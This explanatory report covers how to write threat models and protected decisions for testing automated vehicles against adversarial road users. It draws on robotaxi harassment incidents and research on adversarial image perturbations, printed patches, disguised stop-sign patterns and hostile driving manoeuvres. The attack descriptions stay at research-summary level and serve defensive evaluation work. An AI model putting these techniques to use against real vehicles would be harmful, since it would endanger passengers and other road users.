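# Threat models and protected decisions in testing automated vehicles against adversarial road users

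## How an automated vehicle plans, and how people interfere with it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The most familiar examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo runs them in a growing number of American cities. The software has to cope with people who make mistakes, as any driver does, and with people who interfere on purpose by standing in front of the car, driving around it to provoke a wrong move, putting objects in its way or altering the signs it reads. An adversarial road user is someone who acts in the road environment to make an automated vehicle decide wrongly. Testing a vehicle against such people requires a rough idea of how it makes decisions, because interference can enter at several points and has different effects at each.

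### From sensors to steering

The driving system repeats a chain of steps many times a second. Its sensors are cameras, radar and, on most robotaxis, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception turns their raw measurements into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, and localisation works out where the vehicle is on its map. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner decides what the vehicle does next, and control converts that decision into steering, throttle and braking.

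Planning usually has three layers, which *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes as the typical industrial design. Route planning picks the roads to the destination. Behavioural planning decides whether to cruise, stop, yield, change lane or go. At a junction with traffic lights, for instance, it has to consider both the signal and what the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians are doing. Local planning turns the decision into a trajectory, a series of points for the vehicle to follow, and passes it to control.

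Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A pedestrian 25 metres ahead is 2 metres from the edge of the lane and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. Perception supplies these figures. Prediction puts the pedestrian at the lane edge in about 1.3 seconds, and the car needs 2.5 seconds to get there, so the two would meet. The behavioural layer decides to yield. The local layer plans a stop 5 metres short of the pedestrian, which leaves 20 metres for braking. This requires a steady deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. Control applies the brakes.

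If someone alters what the cameras see, perception is wrong and every later step works correctly from false data. If someone feints towards the lane and turns back, perception is right but prediction is wrong. If someone stands in front of the bumper, perception and prediction are both correct, and the planner correctly keeps the car still, which is what the adversary wanted. This last kind of interference needs no technical skill and accounts for most of the incidents reported in newspapers.

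When Wan and colleagues wrote in 2022, industrial planners mostly used hand-written rules, because learned planners were hard to debug and to hold to safety rules. Some developers, including Tesla and Wayve, have since replaced much of the chain with learned networks. This blurs the boundaries between the layers, but an evaluator can still test whether the vehicle yields.

### Who can take over

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The most relevant difference between levels here is who takes over when the software cannot cope. Up to Level 2, a human drives with help and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the software drives, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the software drives within set limits of place and conditions, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. If the vehicle cannot continue safely, it must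 itself try to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stable stopped state. Level 5 removes the limits on place and conditions.

Robotaxis without a driver are Level 4. Their passengers have no role in driving, and any human help comes over a data link from remote staff, who can advise the car or talk to the riders. This help is not always useful. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which a Waymo got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew had to come out more than ten minutes later.

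Stopping is usually the sensible response when an automated vehicle cannot interpret a situation, but it is also what a person trying to trap the vehicle wants.

### Interference on the street in 2026

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding home through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man crossed the street in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming at them. Griffith reported in The New York Times that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and open its locked doors, and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The car stayed still because Waymo's cars do not move off when a person is close by, and Waymo's software does not let riders take control. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Support told them that it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and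 that they would be all right with the doors locked.

The attack lasted about six minutes and ended more or less by luck. Bystanders had started cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough from the car for it to drive away. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account.

Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, said the support team had stayed on the phone with the riders throughout the incident, which she called very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence". Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time, and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy of not intervening. Another rider, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, told Griffith about a similar incident in Los Angeles, in which his Waymo stood still for around five minutes while five men on e-bikes banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. But he said he had felt safe,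 because the cameras were recording and a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

A worse case followed on 9 May, again in San Francisco. Two men stopped a Waymo at a junction, and one of them grabbed the bumper. The car stayed still, and remote support declined the passenger's request to move it while the men smashed the windows and climbed on top (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1599*). The passenger feared that the men would kill him. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that his ordeal lasted about ten minutes.

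In the much milder Denver case, which came to light in November, a man stopped a Waymo by pulling up in front of it in a Toyota Corolla, then set traffic cones around it and threw eggs at it. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the cones work because the software treats them as marking construction that the car may not drive through. A Waymo investigator told the police of "approximately 30 recorded incidents" by the same suspect, and the company sought charges in seven of them. The figure of 30 is from the police report, as relayed by the local site Denverite and Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*.

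*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the district attorney, who told the Denver Post, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." The same spokesman told Denverite that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to make the man stop. Waymo called vandalism of any kind unacceptable and said it would support any enforcement that officers thought appropriate. Tangermann and Jalopnik both put the total cost at about $2,000, but Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which could add up to much more over 30 incidents.

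In Griffith's report, Waymo describes such incidents as rare but gives no number, and there seems to be no public running total to check the description against. The available figures come from police reports and charge sheets about particular people. Griffith puts the number of trips in 2025 at 15 million. If 150 of them had gone the way Fulop's did, that would be one trip in 100,000, which most people would call rare, but it would also be about three frightening trips a week. Waymo's description may well be accurate, but an evaluator can learn little from it because of the way deliberate attacks come about.

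### Why an adversary differs from a rare event

Suppose that an unusual arrangement of parked vehicles and pedestrians makes a planner stop unnecessarily, and that it occurs by chance once in a million trips. In a fleet that makes 15 million trips a year, this would happen about 15 times a year, in different cities and at different hours, mostly where a stopped car is only a nuisance. An engineer with a long list of faults might reasonably leave that one for later.

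Then one person notices it and learns to set it up. If it works four times out of five and he tries ten times a week, he stops eight cars a week, or over 400 a year. The number of stops now depends on how often he tries and how reliably it works, not on the one-in-a-million figure.

An adversary can also choose where to cause a failure. Wan and colleagues point out that he could provoke an emergency stop on a motorway ramp or block the road outside a fire station, where the same failure would rarely happen by chance. They use this to separate security problems from ordinary safety problems. A security test should concentrate on things the adversary can control, such as cardboard boxes, bicycles and his own car. The weather or the shape of a roadside building may also make a planner go wrong, but nobody can arrange those at will.

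The street cases fit this picture reasonably well. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, dates the first Denver incidents to September, when the service opened there. By late November there had been thirty incidents involving one man, or at least ten a month, against a fleet that Cuthbertson puts at more than 100 vehicles. In an earlier case, the San Francisco District Attorney charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism against Waymo cars, all from a three-day period in June 2024; he pleaded not guilty. The San Francisco charges concern damage to cars rather than attempts to fool their planners. The Denver figure counts only the incidents that Waymo recorded, so it doesn't provide a success rate. Any attempts in which the man set out his cones and the car got away may be missing from the count.

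An evaluator would be unwise to assume that someone who starts exploiting a weakness will soon be stopped. Repetition can make an adversary easier to stop, because someone who does the same thing 30 times leaves a pattern, the cars film him, and the developer can change the software. But in Denver the police had a description of the man and his car's registration, and the prosecutor still declined to act. Changing the software is not simple either, because the cars must still respect cones at real roadworks.

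### Searching for failures in a simulator

Adversaries look for weaknesses, so testers should look for them first, and doing this in a simulator is cheaper and much safer. A driving simulator is a program that feeds the real driving software an artificial scene, moves an artificial car according to the software's commands, and updates the scene to match. A tester can put a simulated pedestrian in front of the car thousands of times without hurting anyone.

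The tester describes the adversary's behaviour as a disturbance, a concrete action or sequence of actions with adjustable numbers. For a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, the numbers might be when they step out and how fast they walk. The tester then defines a safety property, a condition on how events unfold that a computer can check, such as "the car never comes within half a metre of the pedestrian". Falsification is the search for a disturbance that makes the system violate the property.

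Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Five adjustable numbers with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations, which would take a single machine about three years at half a minute per run. An objective function guides the search by scoring how close each run came to a failure. In the pedestrian example, the score could be the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. Suppose the first run gives 2.6 metres. The search changes the numbers a little and gets 1.9, keeps that change, tries another and gets 0.8, and then gets 0.4, which violates the property. An adversary has no reason to keep to a fixed list of test scenes, which might never have contained that combination.

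Distances make convenient scores because they change gradually, but many planning decisions are either/or, such as whether the car goes or stops. From outside, a run in which the car nearly stopped looks the same as one in which it never came close to stopping. Wan and colleagues therefore measured, inside the planner's code, how far its calculations were from producing the other decision. This requires access to the code, which a developer has but an outside evaluator often lacks.

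A single violation found by a search proves that the simulated system has a weakness, though testers still have to check whether the weakness also exists on a real road. Finding no violations proves much less, because a longer or better-designed search might have found one.

A test can also be unfair, perhaps unintentionally. If the simulated pedestrian can leap out 3 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the search will find a collision at once, because no driver could stop in time. Wan and colleagues exclude the equivalent case from their own tests, an obstacle placed directly in the car's path, because the car is right to stop for it and stopping reveals no fault in the planner.

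### What the evaluator writes down first

To avoid biasing the search, the evaluator must define three things in writing before the first run. The threat model describes what the adversary wants, knows, can access and can do, and what the adversary's limits are. The protection is any mechanism meant to keep the vehicle's decisions correct despite the adversary, such as a detector of tampered signs or a more cautious planner. The protected decision is the planning decision that the vehicle must still make correctly when the adversary is present.

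Whether the car passed the test in the January attack depends on how the protected decision is stated. The threat can be described as one adult on foot, without tools, who knows only that the car will not move while he is close to it, and who keeps up the attack for about six minutes. The protection can be described as the planner's rule of staying still near people, together with a support line that will not override it. If the protected decision is "never move while a person is within reach of the car", the car passed throughout the attack. If it is "leave as soon as there is a path that keeps a metre clear of everyone", the result depends on whether such a path opened up before the man left, and the published accounts don't settle that. SFist, a San Francisco news site, suggested that the car should perhaps have tried to get away even at some risk of striking the attacker or a pedestrian,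 a standard by which it failed.

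## Writing the threat model

Whether the car passed in January depended on the wording of the protected decision, and the wording of the threat matters just as much. A protection that defeats 95% of attempts by a passer-by with a cardboard box might defeat none by an engineer with a copy of the planner. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, treats it as a general rule that an attack success rate has no meaning without a defined threat model, and that rates from different threat models are not directly comparable.

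Researchers working on automated vehicles have often ignored the rule. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) complained that some studies of sensor attacks count one misclassified object as a success, while others require the attack to get past a popular defence. Few studies establish whether the car then does anything dangerous.

A usable threat model has seven fields: the adversary's goal, knowledge, access, physical means, numbers, chances to rehearse, and limits. Changing any of them makes some tests valid and others irrelevant.

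### Goal

An adversary may want a crash, a stoppage or a diversion, and whether the car passes a test depends on which. Suppose a man walks to the kerb, and the car brakes to a halt and waits for two minutes. The car passed if he wanted a crash but failed if he wanted to hold it up. The goal also determines the objective function. A search for crashes scores the smallest distance between the car and the man, so it will move him closer and closer to the car. A search for stoppages should count the seconds the car stands still, and its best result may be a man who never comes within 3 metres.

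Diversion is easy to overlook because a test that counts only collisions would record a successful diversion as a pass. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the adversary drives ahead of the victim and shows images on a screen on the back of his vehicle to influence where the victim goes.

### Knowledge and access

Security researchers classify an adversary's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a study of pedestrians who work together to fool a car, defines these terms both for a single model and for the whole vehicle. For a single model, a white-box adversary has the code and the training data, while a black-box adversary sees only its inputs and outputs. For the whole vehicle, white-box knowledge covers the source code, hardware and models, black-box knowledge covers what reaches the sensors and what the car does,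 and grey-box knowledge lies in between. The man in the January attack needed only black-box knowledge of the car, which anyone can get by watching a few Waymos.

Under a black-box threat model, a tester may still look inside the planner to find weaknesses faster, as Wan and colleagues did, so long as an outsider could discover and carry out the resulting disturbance. But the simulated adversary must not react to things a real one couldn't see. In *Beyond Crash*, even an adversary who has studied the victim's model beforehand has no access to its live outputs or planned route. If the simulated adversary moves in response to the planner's next decision, the test doesn't fit that threat model.

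Access means the parts of the system that the adversary can touch. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks that involve heat, separates two adversaries. The first can place or wear heat sources in view of the sensors but cannot change the camera's firmware or the detector. The second has software running on the vehicle's computer. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes an adversary who has already broken in, knows the perception model completely, and can alter data on its way from the sensors to the controls. This is a sensible way to study how much damage an intruder could do, but the results aren't evidence about what a pedestrian could do without that access.

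### Could a road user do it?

Published results don't always make this distinction obvious, and *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) is good practice in looking for it. The study attacked planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate trajectories. A learned network scores each candidate using the camera images, and the planner returns the highest-scoring one. If a safe and an unsafe candidate have similar scores, a small change to the image can swap their order. The study tested four such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. On one of them, DiffusionDrive, the attack raised the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 1.0% to 38.4%.

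To get the 38.4% result, the attacker changes the front camera's image after it is taken and before it reaches the planner. The attacker uses the planner's full internal weights to compute a new alteration for each scene, and changes no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A road user cannot do this. Bouzidi and colleagues describe this adversary as a cyber-attacker who intercepts the camera feed.

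They also tried a single alteration, computed in advance and added to every frame. In this smaller comparison, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 34.7%, against 44.3% with a new alteration each time. The attacker doesn't have to compute anything during the drive but still has to write to the camera feed, so the result doesn't support their suggestion that physical attacks are feasible.

In a third, more realistic version, the attacker puts a printed patch on a vehicle near the victim, which a road user could do in principle. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%, compared with 2.2% for a random pattern, and the other three planners' rates rose by between 1 and 7 percentage points. But the team pasted the patch into recorded images instead of printing it, again with full knowledge of the planner. They also optimised a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it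 on scenes from that same drive, so a real adversary would have needed footage of the encounter before it happened. None of the planners had a separate safety check between the choice of trajectory and the motion command.

The knowledge requirement seems to matter a great deal, because alterations made for one family of planners had almost no effect on another, though the team tested this with changes to the whole image, not with patches. For an evaluator concerned with road users, the 38.4% result is irrelevant, but the 13.6% result is a reason to test printed patches on a track.

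The study's headline success rate needs the same care, because Bouzidi and colleagues count any drop in the driving score as a successful attack. By that measure, the random pattern succeeded against DiffusionDrive 45% of the time and the optimised patch 69%.

### Physical means

This field lists what the adversary can use (his own body, a cardboard box, a car, a printed sign), with sizes and speeds. Each entry permits a set of related disturbances. The evaluator then has to ask whether a given object could change what the automated vehicle does, because fooling one sensor often doesn't change its behavior.

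In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied this problem across 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. They drew graphs in which each node is a physical attack, an error inside the vehicle or a physical consequence such as hard braking. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold for the error to travel further. The nodes also have attributes, including how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many successive frames it lasts and how close to the vehicle it appears. Two experts drew each graph separately and then reconciled their versions.

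Their worked example is an attack that makes a lidar report a vehicle that isn't there. On the short path through the graph, the false vehicle appears directly ahead and the planner brakes hard. This requires a false object at close range, which is difficult to produce within 5 metres of a modern lidar. On the longer path, the false vehicle appears further away and moves. The tracker follows it, prediction extends its movement into the car's path, and the planner brakes hard for a conflict that exists only in the forecast. The false vehicle has to persist for many frames on this path, but it doesn't have to be close. An evaluator who ruled out only the short path would therefore clear the car too early.

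The survey gives good reasons to distrust success rates measured on one component. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines several sensors, the kind most robotaxis use. Small design choices can also make an attack fail. Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, may skip prediction for objects that move too slowly, so a published attack that relies on a false forecast for a parked car would probably fail against it.

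Zhang and colleagues also list 12 threats that they think researchers have neglected, most of which combine errors across sensors or modules. They tested three by inserting the errors directly into recorded driving data. In one test, delaying the lidar data by one second made the detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. This shows the effect of such a delay, but not that anyone on the street could cause it. Two of the untested threats concern planning more directly. One uses false objects beside the road to exploit the planner's caution, and the other uses a sequence of deceptions to hold a vehicle at a junction indefinitely.

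The team asked 15 specialists in vehicle security to check one graph each, for a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects of correctness, at least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct, and 73% thought an expert could draw one for a familiar paper in under an hour. Only eight of the 15 (53%) were satisfied with how the graphs handle uncertainty. The approval is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the sample was small and someone who has published an attack may be inclined to agree with a graph in which it works.

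The graphs are also less useful when a man simply stands in front of the bumper, because there is no error to trace.

### Numbers and rehearsal

KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported in 2024 on a man who stood in front of a Waymo at a red light, left, and came back with a second man. An evaluator can reasonably ask whether the car should back away from one man when the road behind it is empty, but not when a second man is blocking it from behind.

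Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that the number of adversaries also matters in deception. Their adversaries are pedestrians who stay on the pavement and wear shirts with a stop-sign pattern disguised in a flower print. They aim to make a car stop at a junction that has no stop sign. They know something about the car's camera but don't have the car's network, so the team developed the pattern on a different one. The adversaries are therefore black-box with respect to the model and grey-box with respect to the vehicle.

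The team used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and considered 27 driving agents. They tested only Simlingo, a camera-based agent, because it was the only one that reliably stopped for stop signs and kept driving when there were none. They ran each set-up ten times and counted a run as a success when the car came to a complete stop and the agent reported a stop sign as the reason.

A single pedestrian wearing the full pattern never made the car stop, whether standing or walking. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern never made the car stop while standing still, but when they walked alongside it, it stopped in five out of ten runs.

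But two walking pedestrians wearing the flower print without the hidden pattern stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and two in plain shirts stopped it once. With so few runs, five stops with the pattern against three without it is weak evidence that the pattern had any effect. If both prints worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about two times in three. The evidence that the number of pedestrians mattered is much stronger. Across all the shirts, two walking pedestrians stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs, while one walking pedestrian did not stop it in any of 30.

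It's unclear how far this applies to robotaxis. Simlingo sometimes reported stop signs at that junction even when no pedestrians were there. In Zhang and colleagues' graph for misread signs, the error reaches the planner only if map data is absent, and a robotaxi normally has a map. The simulated pedestrians also matched their pace to the car's exact speed, which the simulator supplied. Real pedestrians would have to judge that speed by eye, and would probably need practice.

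The threat model therefore needs a separate field for rehearsal. For an adversary who acts on impulse, the evaluator should report how often a first attempt works. The man in Denver had plenty of opportunity to learn over about 30 recorded incidents, so for an adversary like him the evaluator should let the search run and report the worst disturbance it finds. Repetition helps even an adversary who learns nothing. If each attempt works half the time, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 94%.

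### Limits

Most adversaries don't want to be hurt. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop. An adversary who values his own safety will not step out when the car is closer than that, so the evaluator can drop every test in which he steps out within 15 metres.

The law is a less reliable limit. In Denver, the prosecutor saw no crime because there was no damage. In Los Angeles, police arrested a man who had climbed onto a Waymo and torn parts off it (International Business Times, *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*). An adversary who blocks cars without damaging them may therefore face little legal risk. If the adversary is a driver, the threat model can use traffic rules to limit precisely how he may move.

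An attacker who needs to look innocent can't use crude methods. *Dynamic Deception* uses a flower print for this reason, since two pedestrians who didn't care about being noticed could hold up a stop sign. Any roadside objects the attacker uses must also be things that could plausibly be there anyway.

### A completed threat model

The following model describes a person who stands in front of a robotaxi. It closely resembles the January attack but has a longer time limit because the May attack lasted about ten minutes.

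| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | To keep the car where it is and frighten the passengers |
| Knowledge | Black-box: he knows that the car stays still while a person is close to it |
| Access | The street and the outside of the car; not its software, its data link or its cabin |
| Physical means | His own body, moving at up to 2 metres per second; he may hit the windows but has no tools or objects |
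| Number | One adult; bystanders may watch but do not help him |
| Rehearsal | None, though he may have seen other cars stop for people |
| Limits | He steps out only in front of a car that is stationary or barely moving; he does not mind being filmed; he leaves after ten minutes or when the police arrive |

The entry for physical means excludes some real adversaries. Griffith mentions a man who tried in 2024 to cover a stopped car's sensors. He belongs in another threat model because his attack tests what the car does when its sensors are blocked.

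The evaluator can now use the entries to set a numerical protected decision. Suppose the car is stationary with its front 2 metres from the man, and he wanders off to one side. The car is 5 metres long, so it has to travel 7 metres before its rear is past the place where he stood. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, this takes about 2.65 seconds. The man can cover 5.3 metres in that time. To be sure of staying a metre clear of him even if he heads straight back, the car must wait until he is at least 6.3 metres from its path before setting off.

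A reasonable protected decision, with a little margin, has two parts. The car must not move off while anyone is within 1 metre of its path. If the man stays at least 7 metres from the path and nobody else is in the way, the car must leave within 2 seconds. Between 1 and 7 metres, the evaluator accepts either choice, provided that the car stops again if he returns. The search can then vary how far he wanders, on which side and for how long, and how fast he comes back.

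Under these rules, a man who stands at the bumper for ten minutes can keep the car stopped for ten minutes, and the car still passes the test. Some readers will find this unacceptable, and the passengers in the January and May attacks probably would too. The remedy is to change the protected decision, perhaps by requiring the car to reverse when the road behind is clear. If the threat model instead made the man less persistent, the test would no longer show that someone can hold the car this long.

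### Too broad and too narrow

A threat model needs to limit what the adversary can do, because a test that every planner fails can't distinguish a good planner from a bad one. If a developer writes that a hostile person may do anything to stop the car and the car must always get away, every planner fails, because five people can surround a car and leave it no path that avoids them all. Every planner also fails if one adversary has every kind of access. He can rewrite all the sensor data to show an empty road, and no planner can yield to a pedestrian who appears in none of its inputs. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) avoids this problem by considering physical, remote and privileged access while stating that no adversary has all of them at once.

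A threat model can also be too specific, which is harder to notice because it produces good test results. Suppose the threat model has one man who stands exactly 2 metres in front of the car for 60 seconds and then walks 10 metres away. A planner could pass the test by waiting a minute and driving off without checking where he went.

In the pedestrian study, the car did not stop for an imagined stop sign in any of the 130 runs with one pedestrian, or with two who stood still. A developer whose threat model allowed only those set-ups would have reported a misleadingly perfect record. The number of runs matters too, because a car that passes ten tests out of ten could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

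An evaluator can look for this fault by loosening one field at a time. In the completed example, letting the man run at 4 metres per second instead of 2 raises the safe distance from 6.3 metres to 11.6. A vehicle whose planner uses a fixed 7-metre rule would then set off while he could still get back in front of it.

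## Testing whether another driver can force an unsafe decision

"Drive safely" is too vague for a computer to check. This matters most when the adversarial road user is another driver, because a moving car can provoke many mistakes. It can hide an obstacle or fake a lane change, which may cause the tested car to leave its lane, hit a cyclist or run into a third vehicle. An evaluator needs a checkable safety property for each of these mistakes.

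The fullest worked example is ACERO, a tool that uses a simulator to search for hostile manoeuvres. Song, Ozmen and colleagues at Purdue University presented it in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* at the 2023 USENIX Security conference. Their adversary drives one vehicle near the tested car and wants the tested car to crash into someone or something else, while his own vehicle stays undamaged and he appears to have done nothing wrong. He knows which driving software the tested car runs and can rehearse against it in a simulator, but on the road he observes only the car's speed and position.

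An attacker could realistically rehearse on the two systems that Song and colleagues tested, because both are open source. Waymo could run the same kind of rehearsal on its own software, but an outsider could not.

### Seven properties

Song and colleagues derived seven properties, which they call missions, from the standards of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. They wrote these in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how events unfold over time. They needed only one temporal operator, "always", written □. For example, □(speed < 30) means that the speed stays below 30 throughout a run.

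The formulas use two measurements. Dist is the shortest distance from the car to an area it must not enter. Time to collision, or TTC, is the number of seconds before the car would hit another object if both kept their current velocities. The symbol τ stands for the shortest acceptable TTC.

| Mission | What the car must do | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| StayLane | Keep to its lane | □(Dist(car, area outside lane) > 0) |
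| DriveAllowed | Keep out of forbidden areas, such as pavements | □(Dist(car, forbidden area) > 0) |
| FollowCar | Follow the vehicle ahead safely | □(TTC(car, vehicle ahead) > τ) |
| ReactSO | Respond to static obstacles | □(TTC(car, obstacle) > τ) |
| ReactLC | Respond to vehicles that cut in | □(TTC(car, vehicle cutting in) > τ) |
| ReactEV | Respond to oncoming vehicles | □(TTC(car, oncoming vehicle) > τ) |
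| ReactMO | Respond to bicycles, pedestrians and animals | □(TTC(car, bicycle) > τ and TTC(car, pedestrian) > τ and TTC(car, animal) > τ) |

A car that never moved would satisfy nearly all of these properties. Detecting needless stops therefore requires another kind of property, the planning invariant, which is explained in the next section.

It is easy to write a formula that permits the unsafe behaviour it was meant to rule out. *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025), a follow-on project, gives an example for crosswalks: always, if a pedestrian is crossing, then eventually the vehicle stops before the crosswalk. Because "eventually" has no deadline, the formula would still be true if the car drove straight past the pedestrian and stopped at the crosswalk only on a later trip. Metric temporal logic, a related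 notation, avoids this problem by attaching a time limit to each operator. Celik and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and they admit that complex properties were hard to express.

### Time to collision with numbers

For two vehicles in line, the time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the tested car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 24 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 12 metres per second, the gap is closing at 8 metres per second and the time to collision is 3 seconds.

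For FollowCar, the threshold τ is a driver's reaction time plus the time the car takes to stop under full braking. If the driver reacts in 1 second and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, stopping in 2.5 seconds, τ is 3.5 seconds. The car's time to collision is half a second below that, so it has violated the property. For the other four missions that use time to collision, τ is the braking time alone, which would be 2.5 seconds here.

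FollowCar permits tailgating at a matched speed because it relies on time to collision. If both vehicles were travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap would not be closing, so the time to collision would be infinite even with 2 metres between them. An evaluator can rule this out by adding a minimum distance.

### What the hostile driver may not do

ACERO imposes seven constraints on the hostile driver, because the easiest way to cause a crash would otherwise be to drive into the victim vehicle. He must obey signals and speed limits, which excludes running a red light, and he must stay on the correct side of the road, which excludes a head-on charge. He cannot press the brake and throttle together, because he might lose control. He cannot use more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering, which excludes slamming on the brakes in front of the victim. He cannot hit anyone. He must also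 keep a safe time to collision when he follows another vehicle, which excludes tailgating, and when he changes lanes, which excludes cutting in without room.

A driver who keeps to these rules has what Song and colleagues call "low liability" only in a limited sense. The constraints cover two kinds of traffic law, and a driver could satisfy all seven and still be guilty of careless driving in many places. The safe-distance rules inherit a weakness of time to collision, so they would let the driver follow a metre behind another car at a matched speed. The 60% limit, on the other hand, forbids a full emergency stop, which is legal when a child runs into the road. An evaluator who borrows the list should check it against local law first.

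### How the search works

The objective function is a robustness score, which measures by how much a property holds or fails. For the missions that use time to collision, the score is the time to collision minus τ, so the car in the example scores −0.5. For StayLane and DriveAllowed, it is the distance to the forbidden area. The score is positive when the property holds and negative when the car has violated it. Because the property must always hold, the score for the whole run is the lowest score at any moment.

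At each step, ACERO computes where the hostile car could go next, divides that region into a grid, and takes a candidate move from each cell. It tries every candidate in the simulator, discards any that breaks a constraint, and keeps the one that gives the tested car the lowest score. If several tie, it picks the one that ends closest to the tested car. The next round concentrates on moves in the direction that just worked.

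To try several moves from the same moment, ACERO restarts the scene and replays everything up to that moment. Putting the cars back where they were isn't enough, because the driving software may have stored earlier camera frames, and moving the cars doesn't erase them.

Each search targets one mission, because a manoeuvre that pushes the car towards the kerb is rarely the one that sends it into a third vehicle, and a combined score would guide the search towards both.

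Hundreds of successful manoeuvres may exploit only a few weaknesses, so ACERO groups those whose paths have a similar shape. Four of the researchers then went through the driving logs to find the cause behind each group. The number of groups depends partly on how similar two paths must be to be grouped together, and Song and colleagues set that threshold separately for different missions.

### What ACERO found

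The team tested openpilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, and Autoware, which is intended for Level 4. The tests ran in CARLA, on a motorway, a roundabout and a T-junction. openpilot was tested on the StayLane and FollowCar missions, and Autoware on the other five. Each of the seven missions had 500 test cases with default weather and only the traffic the mission needed, and another 500 with varied weather and extra traffic, for a total of 7,000.

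ACERO found 219 successful attacks on openpilot in 2,000 cases (11%) and 122 on Autoware in 5,000 (2.4%). The systems had no mission in common, so the lower rate doesn't show that Autoware is safer. The 341 attacks fell into 28 groups, 13 for openpilot and 15 for Autoware. In 73.3% of the attacks, the tested car hit a third party or an object: another vehicle in 57.8%, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5% and a static object in 7%. In the other 91 attacks, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything.

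Autoware never violated DriveAllowed in 1,000 cases. Song and colleagues explain that Autoware fixes its route before departure and changes it only when given a new destination, so another driver's manoeuvres could not divert it. This explanation is more convincing than the count alone because it gives a reason to expect the same result in places they did not test.

Extra traffic and varied weather cut total violations from 179 to 162. The researchers think the other vehicles got in the attacker's way. This can't be the whole explanation, because FollowCar violations nearly doubled, from 40 to 78.

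To test whether the robustness score helped, they ran 700 more cases in which the hostile driver kept to the constraints but chose his moves without using the score. They report violations in 1.4% of these cases but also give the count as 16, which would be 2.3%. Depending on which figure is right, the guided search found violations between two and three and a half times as often.

The advantage of guidance is less certain per hour of computing. A guided case on openpilot took about 250 seconds and an unguided one about 12, so an evaluator could run some 20 unguided cases in the time of one guided case. At a violation rate of 1.4%, those 20 would yield about 0.3 violations, against 0.11 for the guided case. The comparison is rough because the 1.4% is an average over all the missions, but it suggests that random driving is worth trying first when the software starts quickly. Autoware takes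 over five minutes to set up, so guidance adds proportionately less to the total time.

The number of attacks a test finds also depends on the search algorithm. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) put a hostile driver at the head of a line of cars, where he tried to make the cars behind him hit each other. Those cars used simple adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set gap. In tests that began from rest, one standard algorithm found 1,594 successful attacks and another found 369, with the same number of tries against the same cars.

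### Would the attacks work twice?

Song and colleagues replayed one attack from each group in 14 preset weather conditions. On average, the attacks on openpilot worked in 36.8% of the conditions and those on Autoware in 22.9%. Four of the Autoware attacks failed in all 14. Rain made the attacks slightly less reliable, mainly because the hostile car tended to crash.

They also replayed each attack ten times with random errors of up to 5% in each throttle, brake and steering command, to simulate imprecise driving. About a quarter of the replays still succeeded (25.4% for openpilot and 26.7% for Autoware). They conclude that a human driver might still carry out these attacks without following the planned path exactly.

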